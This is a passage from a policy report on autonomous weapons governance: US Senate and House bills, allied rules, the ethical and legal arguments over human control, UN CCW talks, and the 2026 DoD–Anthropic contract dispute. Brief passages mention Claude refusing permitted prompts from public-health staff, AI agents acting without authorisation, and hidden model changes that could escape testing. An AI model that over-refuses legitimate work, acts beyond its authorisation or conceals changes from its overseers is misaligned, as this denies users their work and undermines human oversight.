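Section 1647 would partly close the gap on decision support. It would cover AI that helps to validate a target or supports the decision to engage it, which would include the truck software even when it runs on a headquarters screen. But one of the ten exceptions is for "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", and a DoD lawyer could use it to exclude the same software.

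The text's general duties closely follow DoD's five ethical principles but drop bias as a separate concern. The committee replaced the commitment to take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias with one to take "deliberate steps to ensure accuracy", even though software can be accurate on average and still be biased.

#### Review, incidents and nuclear weapons

Section 1647 would keep the directive's two reviews but reduce the number of officials who must approve each one from three to one. The under secretary for research and engineering, or another person the defense secretary designates, would have to verify the system after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The under secretary for policy would lose a formal vote. The review would otherwise be stricter, because it would also cover targeting software and each approval would lapse after three years.

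The section has no formal waiver procedure. Instead, the committee added that nothing in it should prevent the rapid deployment of AI-based capabilities in a national security crisis, conflict or war. DoD could treat this as a waiver that nobody has to sign or report, and it would apply when DoD would be using the weapons.

DoD would also have to keep a central repository of incidents, modelled on aviation safety reporting. It would cover malfunctions, unexpected behaviour, near misses, and cases in which a system selected a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody fired. This could be one of the most useful parts of the text. When an analyst rejects a flagged truck after noticing that it belongs to a farmer, the error may go unrecorded today. Officials could use records of such errors to estimate error rates in the field, and investigators could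 consult them after a wrongful strike. The findings would circulate within DoD, and the defence committees would receive an annual report on the whole section until 2037.

Under the clearest prohibition, DoD could not use AI or autonomy for the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon unless another statute allowed it. The 2024 Framework had a broader rule that also protected the steps that inform a president's decision. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had proposed a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, but the committee left it out, according to the Arms Control Association.

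Two nearby sections would support these requirements. Section 1642 would require binding security standards for AI agents by 15 December 2027, including limits on what each agent may do and procedures for containing one that acts without authorisation. Section 1649 would require DoD to study whether personnel who rely on AI lose essential skills, and how well they perform when it is unavailable. This matters for human oversight because operators who can no longer identify a target unaided are poorly placed to catch the software's errors.

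### The House version and two stricter Senate bills

The House preferred to leave the details to DoD. According to the Arms Control Association, the House version instructed the department to update its own directive, taking many of the same issues into account. That would have required DoD to address those issues but not to reach any particular conclusion, and a later secretary could have changed what it decided.

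Individual Senate Democrats proposed tighter rules than the committee adopted. Gillibrand introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, on 2 June. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act of 2026* on 8 June.

| Question | Senate committee text | HALO Act | S. 4656 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover software that recommends targets? | Yes, unless the exception for non-weapons applies | Probably only as part of a weapon | Yes, explicitly |
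| Who approves a system? | One under secretary or a designee, after consulting the vice chairman | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman, jointly, before development | One official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman, in writing |
| What must people be able to do? | Exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" | Override or stop the system, under clear procedures |
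| Is anyone named as accountable? | No specific person | A commander for each engagement or class of engagements | The responsible decision-makers and operators, in the notice to Congress |

The HALO Act most directly addresses the fear of overnight policy changes. It would hold weapons to DoD's 2020 ethical principles and its 2022 plan for responsible AI as they stood on 1 January 2025. DoD could still revise those documents, but it would have to publish any revision at least 30 days before it took effect. Because the 2020 principles include the commitment on bias, the bill would give that commitment a basis in law.

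Some of Schiff's other provisions would be militarily limiting or hard to apply. An uncrewed weapon that lost contact with its operator could not select and attack any target that a person had not already selected. This would stop a jammed drone from choosing its own targets, but one of the main military reasons for giving drones autonomy is to let them keep operating when jammed. The "designated commander" would be the highest-ranking officer in the chain with operational or administrative command over the weapon. Read literally, this could make a general in a distant headquarters answerable for a strike that a captain approved.

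Gillibrand's bill comes closest to a checklist. Before approving a high-consequence use, the official would have to confirm that DoD had completed realistic tests, a legal review, operator training, fallback procedures, logging and continuous monitoring, among other steps, "as appropriate to the application". DoD would notify the armed services committees 15 days before it first deployed a new category of such AI, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. The advance notice would give Congress a chance to object before deployment, but only once for each category, so DoD might deploy a second, worse truck-recognition system without notifying Congress.

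### The negotiated bill of December 2026

The House passed its defence bill on 22 July. On 8 December, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text that negotiators from the two chambers had agreed, which the House print calls the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The text is public, but this report has not confirmed whether it includes section 1647, the House alternative or some mixture of the two. Its first two titles contain narrower measures, including autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels and standards for autonomous defences against small drones. The Senate committee had placed its main AI provisions much later in its own bill.

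When its text was released, the bill still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. Its enactment is unconfirmed, so section 1647 is best read as a detailed proposal with support from both parties.

### Britain, NATO and the European Union

Britain relies on a binding Ministry of Defence directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, published in November 2024. It implements five ethical principles from 2022, including bias and harm mitigation. Project teams must assess ethical risks, and each major defence organisation has a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. JSP 936 applies to AI throughout its life, whether or not the AI is part of a weapon, so it avoids the American difficulty over whether recommendation software counts as a weapon. But ministers can amend it without a vote in Parliament, so it faces the same complaint about permanence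 as Directive 3000.09.

NATO's members adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch off a system that malfunctions, much as the Senate committee proposed. Shared principles help allies that fight together and exchange data, because errors in one country's target list can lead another to carry out a wrongful strike. But the principles don't set a threshold that systems must meet, and each government decides how to apply them to its own forces. NATO created a review board in 2022 to help turn them into practical standards.

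The EU AI Act is a binding statute with many of the requirements that American reformers want. It requires risk management, suitable data, logging and human oversight for high-risk civilian systems, but exempts systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU lawmakers reasoned that national security remains the responsibility of each member state and that international law is the better framework for military AI. Because the exemption covers only exclusive use, the Act applies if a police force adopts a military face-recognition system for ordinary law enforcement.

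### Whether a statute would freeze practice

Opponents of legislation argue that military AI changes too quickly for Congress, a concern that Senator Rounds raised even about policy. Definitions are the part of a statute most vulnerable to such change. A rule that depends on whether an operator selected the target is already hard to apply to drone swarms, and a three-year approval fits poorly with software that a vendor updates every month. A bad statute is also harder to correct than a bad directive, because amending it takes a majority in both chambers rather than one official's signature.

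Supporters can reply that Congress returns to defence policy every year. The Senate committee's bill would amend a ban on certain foreign AI that Congress had enacted only months earlier. It would add ten Chinese developers by name and turn a duty to "consider issuing" guidance into a duty to issue it. This shows that Congress can update a statute quickly. A duty to test a weapon before using it does not need the constant revision that a list of companies does. The committee also described section 1647 as temporary, until the technology needs less direct oversight, although it set no expiry date.

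Words such as "practicable" and "appropriate" can fit any future weapon because they leave the decision to DoD, which helps a statute last but also weakens it. A law written in these terms cannot guarantee a particular error rate or a minimum time for human review, but it can guarantee that records exist, that a senior official approves each system and that Congress receives reports. None of those duties depends on the state of the technology, and Congress can enforce them through the budget. Elsewhere in the same bill, the committee would withhold some funds until DoD reports on how it buys software, but it attached no such condition to section 1647.

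## The case for requiring a human decision before lethal force

The bills in Congress would let DoD field an autonomous weapon once officials had tested and approved it. Many governments and campaign groups think no amount of testing is enough, because a person should make the decision to kill. In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) President Mirjana Spoljaric called "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" a "moral red line", according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. The ICRC's opinion matters to governments because the Geneva Conventions give it a formal role in protecting war victims.

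Supporters define a human decision differently. The strictest want a person to look at each target and approve it. Others would accept a person choosing a type of target, a place and a short period, then letting the weapon find individual targets. A ship's automatic gun could meet this looser standard, though not the strict one.

### The legal argument

The first premise of the legal argument is that distinction and proportionality depend on context. A man with a rifle may be a fighter or a farmer guarding sheep. A fighter who drops his rifle and raises both hands gains legal protection at that moment. The military value of a strike, which proportionality weighs against civilian harm, can change within an hour if the front line moves.

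The second premise is that these rules bind people. Additional Protocol I places the duty to verify targets on those who plan or decide on an attack, and a weapon cannot hold a legal duty. Supporters conclude that a person must make these judgments for each attack. The philosopher Peter Asaro made an influential version of this argument in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), comparing the decision to kill with a court's decision. He argues that due process includes a chance to appeal to human reason about whether a rule fits the case, so an automated verdict would be objectionable even if the software had a good record.

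The premises do not specify how many targets one human judgment may cover. A single legal "attack" can include dozens of strikes. A commander who releases ten drones into a valley that holds only enemy armour has therefore arguably made the required judgment without approving any particular tank.

In *"Out of the Loop"* (2013), Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two lawyers then at the US Naval War College, argued that commanders could judge proportionality in advance by deciding how much civilian harm is acceptable for each type of target. The weapon would hold fire whenever its estimate was higher. A cautious commander could set the limit for trucks at zero. This works only if the software reliably detects people and destroying the truck is still worth as much as when the commander set the limit.

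The roboticist Ronald Arkin went further in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), arguing that machines may come to obey the rules better than soldiers do. A robot does not have to shoot first to protect itself, and it feels no fear or desire for revenge. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily.

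The survey is good evidence that soldiers fall short of the law, but it does not show that machines would do better. A frightened soldier is also the wrong comparison for many of the weapons at issue, because the operator of a remotely piloted drone is already out of danger. Armies can therefore remove much of the fear and still have a person make the decision. Arkin accepted that the technology was not ready and later supported a moratorium, though not a ban.

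If machines were better than trained people at telling fighters from civilians, requiring humans to select targets would lead to more civilian deaths. The legal argument would then depend on the second premise alone. States might try to satisfy it by holding the commander responsible for whatever the weapon did, although it may be unfair to blame someone for an error that nobody could foresee.

### The argument from dignity

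Supporters of the dignity argument object to machine killing even when it is accurate. They hold that killing a person is justified only if someone recognises the victim as a human being and judges that there is sufficient reason to kill them. In their view a machine can do neither, because it only matches sensor readings to a pattern. They conclude that killing by machine wrongs its victims, including enemy soldiers who are lawful targets.

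Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made this case to the Human Rights Council in 2013 and called for national moratoria on autonomous weapons. An ICRC expert has since said that autonomous weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", according to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

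But human killing in war seldom meets this standard. An artillery crew may fire at map coordinates 20 kilometres away and never see the people it kills. In *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?* (2016), the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubted that death from an autonomous weapon violates dignity more than death from a conventional one. Civilians might also care more about surviving than about who or what decided to kill them. If an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians as a human crew would, it would be hard to defend to their families a rule that required the crew to protect civilians' dignity.

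Supporters can answer that the artillery officer had reasons for firing and could have refused. That difference is real, but it doesn't show how many extra deaths would be worth accepting to preserve it. Amanda Sharkey, who is sympathetic to restrictions, advised against relying mainly on dignity in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019), partly because people understand the word in many different ways.

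The dignity argument applies to decision-support software as well as autonomous weapons. If an analyst approves a flagged truck as a target after a few seconds, nobody has seriously considered the people inside it, even though a human technically made the decision. The concern is greater if people tend to approve what the software shows them.

Public opinion has some legal relevance because the Martens clause, a long-standing provision in the law of war, refers to "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 94% of British respondents to an October 2026 survey supported a treaty to control the use of AI weapons. The survey came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty, and support for "control" could mean anything from a ban to a testing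 requirement.

### The argument from predictability

A person who activates an autonomous weapon does not choose the exact target, time or place of the strike. The weapon fires when its sensors detect something that matches a stored profile. Its users therefore probably won't know who or what it will hit, as the ICRC argued in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*. Attackers need to foresee the effects of an attack to judge whether it is lawful, so on this argument they should not launch an attack whose effects they cannot foresee.

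In the worked example, 33 of the software's 42 flags were wrong in the district with few targets. An analyst using a decision-support system can still reject those 33 bad recommendations, but an autonomous weapon could act on them and strike 33 wrong vehicles. A commander who knew the error rate could predict roughly how many mistakes the weapon would make, but not which vehicles it would hit or who would be in them.

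Critics reply that armies have long used weapons that act after release. A landmine explodes when someone steps on it. A homing missile adjusts its course after launch without human input, and this is not generally thought to make every homing missile unlawful.

Landmines, however, better support the case for requiring a human decision. Most countries have banned anti-personnel mines under a 1997 treaty, largely because their users could not know who would step on them, sometimes decades later. Missiles are more acceptable because their seekers usually search a small area for seconds or minutes, so little can change after a person chooses the target. A drone that searches a populated province for a week is more like a mine. On this reasoning, a weapon's acceptability depends on how much the situation can change between the last human judgment and the impact. Limits on how long and how widely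 the weapon can search would reduce that change.

The same reasoning also helps answer the objection that people exercise judgment when they design, test and deploy a weapon. The American standard of "appropriate" judgment relies partly on this idea. Engineers can decide that a drone should never attack ambulances, and a commander can decide to use it only at sea. But neither can know in January that a family will climb into a particular truck in June. Earlier judgments can adequately replace later ones only when people correctly anticipated the conditions the weapon encounters.

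### What meaningful human control would demand

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It appealed to governments partly because they could support it before agreeing on what it meant. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre tried to make it more precise in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). In their account, control is meaningful when people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; when they know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to judge whether the attack is lawful; and when the weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, allow them to control it effectively.

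This version, which is close to Directive 3000.09, does not require anyone to approve each target. Treaty supporters generally want more specific limits. The table applies their main proposals to a hypothetical drone that hunts vehicles.

| Limit on | Possible rule for the drone | What the military would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Tanks and missile launchers, but not pickup trucks or people | Autonomous attacks on fighters who use civilian vehicles |
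| Area | One valley that the commander's staff have studied | Searches across a whole province |
| Duration | 30 minutes, after which the drone returns or disarms itself | Drones that wait for days until a target appears |
| Setting | Only places without civilians | Most autonomous use in towns |
| Human intervention | An operator can cancel the attack, and the drone breaks off if it loses contact | Autonomous target selection under jamming |

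The directive already requires weapons to operate within the time and area the commander intended, but a commander could intend an entire province for a week. A treaty of this kind would limit the area and duration enough for the commander to foresee the effects. The ICRC has not proposed maximum figures, and no single figure would suit both the open sea and a crowded suburb.

The last row of the table involves the greatest military disadvantage, because drones need autonomy most when an enemy jams them. The HALO Act compromises by letting a drone that loses contact attack only a target that a person has already selected. Nobody can then call off the strike if civilians appear in the last few seconds.

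A power to intervene is also useless if the operator lacks the time or information to use it. An operator supervising 50 drones has formal authority over all of them but could not realistically check each attack. A treaty could require enough staff and time for real supervision, but governments would struggle to verify compliance from outside, because a drone that needs approval for each shot may look identical to one that does not.

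### The ICRC's plan to ban some weapons and regulate the rest

In 2021, the ICRC recommended prohibiting two kinds of autonomous weapons rather than all of them. The first is weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, such as a weapon that keeps learning new target profiles after deployment. The second is weapons that target people directly.

The second ban rests on both dignity and law. Software may recognise a human shape, but it has much more difficulty recognising that a person is surrendering, too badly wounded to fight, or a civilian who has picked up a rifle for self-defence. Military objects are usually easier to classify. A battle tank is a military objective wherever it is, although a pickup truck is one only because of how somebody is using it.

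The ICRC would apply a combination of the limits in the table to all other autonomous weapons. For example, it would restrict their targets to objects that are military by nature, and their use to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. It would also limit the scale of an attack and require human supervisors who can intervene in time. These limits would still let a ship's gun shoot down missiles automatically, but would bar a drone from choosing pickup trucks to attack.

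The ICRC's plan avoids the weakest point of a total ban, which would forbid defensive systems that protect crews and pose little danger to civilians. But officials would still have to decide how much unpredictability is too much, since no complex weapon is perfectly predictable. The line between targeting people and targeting objects is also hard to justify, because attacks on tanks kill the crews inside. Someone who thinks machine killing is wrong in itself may ask why it matters that the crew is in a tank. The distinction makes more sense as a way to reduce mistakes than as a full answer to the dignity argument.

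### Negotiations at the United Nations

Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols are separate agreements on particular weapons. One banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had put them into wide use, and treaty supporters would like to repeat that success. But members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, and they last adopted a protocol in 2003, as Løvold noted.

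In 2017 the talks moved to a formal Group of Governmental Experts. Its chair circulated drafts of a "rolling text", which delegates revise as they negotiate. The drafts of 2024 and 2025 defined a lethal autonomous weapon much as Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous one. They called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and included limits on targets, duration, area and scale similar to the ICRC's. "Context-appropriate" was a compromise between the American wording and the campaigners' demand for control, and it did not specify how much control any situation requires.

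On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Treaty supporters were less pleased, and *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) called the experts' report heavily watered down. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group, so his judgments come from one side of the dispute.

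#### Votes in the General Assembly

No state can veto a UN General Assembly resolution, but these resolutions do not oblige anyone to negotiate. They are useful mainly for showing where governments stand. In 2023, 164 states in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, supported a resolution from Austria and 43 co-sponsors that stressed the urgent need to address autonomous weapons, according to the ICRC. In December 2024, the full Assembly adopted a second resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions.

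The First Committee voted again on 29 October 2026, on a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". According to Løvold, 163 states voted for it, 9 abstained, and Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The United States had supported the 2023 and 2024 resolutions, so its vote marked a change in policy that the totals don't show.

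The 163 may not all support a binding treaty, because an "instrument" can be voluntary. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a better estimate of support for a treaty. The group is a campaign coalition, but its figure is close to the roughly 100 countries that Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reported as favouring binding rules.

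#### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November for a review conference, which they hold every five years or so. Guterres and the ICRC had wanted a binding agreement in 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations, with a draft protocol due in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower schedule of 15 days a year and a draft by 2028.

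A clear majority backed the slower plan early in the week, according to Løvold, but it lost substance through successive changes of wording:

- By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main provisions in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" was a possible replacement for "negotiate".
- On Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
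- Overnight, this became "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements.
- At about 2:00 on Saturday, the text still included the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both.
- By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

The UN conference gave the expert group a mandate to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. Members will not decide whether it should be binding until they have drafted it, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Julien Thöni, the presiding Swiss ambassador, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, compared the outcome to a glass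 half full or half empty, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported.

This is modest progress at best. The group now has a task and a date, but any member can still refuse to make what it produces binding. Armies also have two more years to buy the weapons in quantity, which would make limits harder to accept. Campaigners say that some forces have already used drones that can strike independently, though not yet widely.

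### Where five military powers stand

The United States does not support a ban and prefers voluntary norms. In a 2018 paper on humanitarian benefits, it argued that automated targeting could let weapons strike military objectives "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage", as the Congressional Research Service notes. Senior officials have said that competitors might compel the United States to develop such weapons. Its main diplomatic alternative to a treaty is a 2023 political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by late 2024. The declaration is not legally binding, and Russia and China have not endorsed it.

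Russia argues that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. In a 2024 working paper, it wrote that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests, according to Jurist. By most accounts, Russia was also the most obstructive participant in November. The head of its delegation reportedly said Moscow had not authorised agreement to "negotiations" of any kind. Still, the two governments' positions overlapped enough that the final text suited both.

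China's position is less strict than it sounds. In 2018 it said it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. A working paper from the same year defined these weapons by five features, including that nobody can stop them after activation and that they can evolve beyond human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban in those terms would restrict China little. A 2022 paper separated "unacceptable" systems from "acceptable" ones and proposed prohibiting only the unacceptable ones. The ICRC's plan has a similar structure, but China's unacceptable category is much narrower.

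India has called a binding treaty premature and wants discussion to stay in the CCW. It voted against the General Assembly resolution in 2023, warning that a parallel process would duplicate the CCW's work. India and China were not among the five opponents in October 2026, but that resolution sent the matter back to the CCW, where both have a veto. Their votes are therefore weak evidence of whether they would accept a treaty.

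Israel holds that existing law is sufficient and that autonomy may make attacks more precise. It has told the expert group that human judgment will always be part of the process, applied at various stages of a weapon's life. This position would allow a weapon to select individual targets after launch, as the Israeli-made Harpy already can. Reuters listed Israel with the United States and Russia among the arms producers that opposed binding rules in November.

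Some observers and former military officials told the same agency that supporters should be ready to leave the CCW. Governments did this to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, without needing consensus among the major powers. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could have clearer rules than Russia or the United States would accept. It might also influence companies that sell to its members and armies that fight alongside them. But none of these five powers joined either treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the mine ban because of the threat from Russia.

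## The case for limits set by the companies that supply the models

A treaty needs the agreement of many governments, but a company can restrict the use of its own product in the next contract it signs. Some AI developers think they are entitled to do this, and sometimes should, when a customer wants a model for work it cannot do reliably. Suppose the company that makes the truck software knows from its own tests that false flags triple in dusty weather. It could sell the software to analysts who check each flag, and refuse to sell it for a drone that fires at whatever the software flags. If it sold the software for the drone anyway, it would share the moral blame for deaths it had expected.

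The opposing view is that only elected governments should decide how to use lawful force. A company has no voters, sees little of the mission and may have commercial or political motives for its rules. According to CGTN (2026), acting attorney general Todd Blanche said in April 2026 that military authority belongs to the president and DoD, "not a tech company".

Both views had a public trial in 2026, in a dispute between DoD and Anthropic, the developer of the language model Claude.

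### "Any lawful use"

In July 2025 DoD's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's usage policy for DoD allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). DoD at first saw no security problem in these limits. While the limits were in force, its counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting.

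That autumn DoD told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses" before Claude could join the GenAI.mil platform. Hegseth made this general policy on 9 January 2026, when he ordered officials in a memorandum to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

The phrase leaves permitted uses to the law and, in practice, to DoD's lawyers. It would therefore allow DoD to use Claude in an autonomous weapon it had approved under Directive 3000.09. If DoD later loosened the directive, it could use Claude more widely without negotiating again.

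Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that the limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". Anthropic thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, but its main objection was that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing law. A developer has special expertise on its model's reliability but no special authority on what surveillance law should allow.

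Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over DoD, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses or be designated a supply chain risk. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation implies that Claude is a danger to national security, while compelling its supply implies that it is essential.

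Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. In his statement, he accepted that DoD, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said that some uses were beyond what current technology could do safely and reliably.

### The government's measures

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving DoD and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. He also told defence contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to DoD. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws. No American company had publicly received this designation before, according to CGTN.

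Michael set out the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. He also said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected DoD to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits.

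If Michael described that meeting accurately, it is the best evidence for the government's position. A commander cannot wait for an executive to answer the phone, and a company that grants exceptions during a battle has a say in the battle, whatever it intends. But Amodei had told DoD before the designation that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation abroad, and the California court found no evidence that the company had sought a say in operations beyond its usage limits.

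Michael kept negotiating. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two designations and two rulings

The designations relied on different laws, so Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled most of them illegal on 27 August. The law in that case covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a sensitive system, and she held that openly insisting on a contract term is nothing like sabotage. She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued only that it could not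 trust Anthropic.

The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the other case, refused in April to suspend the second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage DoD's access to AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

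The law in the Washington case, which dates from 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas held that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He also found that DoD had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept DoD's demands or risk the same label.

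The rulings differ on the government's motive but are compatible on the law, because the Washington judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. Neither court decided whether Claude was reliable enough for an autonomous weapon, and Lin stressed that DoD was free to choose another supplier.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would grant it. Unless it does, the September ruling lets DoD keep Claude out of its systems.

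### Limits in the contract, in the model and in the service

Anthropic's contract terms had no effect on the software, though much of the argument treated them as if they could shut it off. Anthropic could not see DoD's prompts to Claude or block a prohibited use, so it could learn of a breach only from someone else. Michael cited an executive's question to a contractor about how the military had used Claude as a reason for distrust, but a supplier has to ask roughly that question to check whether such a clause is being followed.

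Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests, which works without anyone reporting a breach but is crude. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners arranged a fix. A model asked to rank ten trucks by military value also cannot detect whether an analyst or a drone will act on the ranking. Trained refusals are therefore poorly suited to enforcing a ban on autonomous weapons.

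DoD asked OpenAI for a custom model with "minimal refusal rates", according to documents obtained by The Intercept (2026). The request is reasonable because intelligence analysts routinely have to read and write about bombs. But the same change would make the model less likely to refuse an unlawful or mistaken order.

Commanders worry most about a supplier's power to withdraw service. If the software runs on the supplier's own servers, the supplier may be able to cut it off mid-mission. But Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a Claude model after it was deployed at DoD. The company could only stop providing new versions or train them to behave differently. The Washington majority considered that enough of a risk, because DoD "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". DoD and its cloud providers test each new version before use, but a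 test could miss a deliberately hidden change.

### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI agreed terms with DoD for classified work as the department's dispute with Anthropic reached a crisis, then announced amendments after a public backlash, according to Lawfare. The contract language OpenAI published allows DoD to use its models for all lawful purposes, but bars using them to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or DoD policy requires human control. One amendment ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

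These clauses cover the same two subjects as Anthropic's, but the one on weapons depends on the government's rules. That clause may prohibit little, since Directive 3000.09 does not require approval of each target. Anthropic's limit would have stayed the same even if DoD had rewritten the directive. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, because Anthropic had just lost the government's business to OpenAI.

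Google reportedly accepted a similar arrangement in April. Its agreement is said to permit any lawful government use, to discourage autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, and to give Google no veto over operations.

On 1 May DoD announced agreements with eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained in her July *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that DoD had released no meaningful information about the agreements' safeguards. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained by suing. Many are heavily redacted, and most concern the 2025 prototype deals. All four of the original suppliers agreed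 in them to exchange information with DoD, so their role goes beyond selling a finished product. The papers do not show what limits, if any, most suppliers kept for classified work.

### The supplier clauses of NSPM-11

NSPM-11, signed three months after the designation, turned the government's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. A company also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Like the Washington judges, the White House was concerned with what a supplier could do, regardless of its motives.

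The rule on modifications helps safety in one respect. If a supplier could change the truck software overnight, last month's test results would no longer apply to the version the commander is using. But if the supplier discovers that its latest update triples the false flags, it is not allowed to withdraw the update on its own. It must persuade an official to act, and the memorandum sets no deadline for that official to respond.

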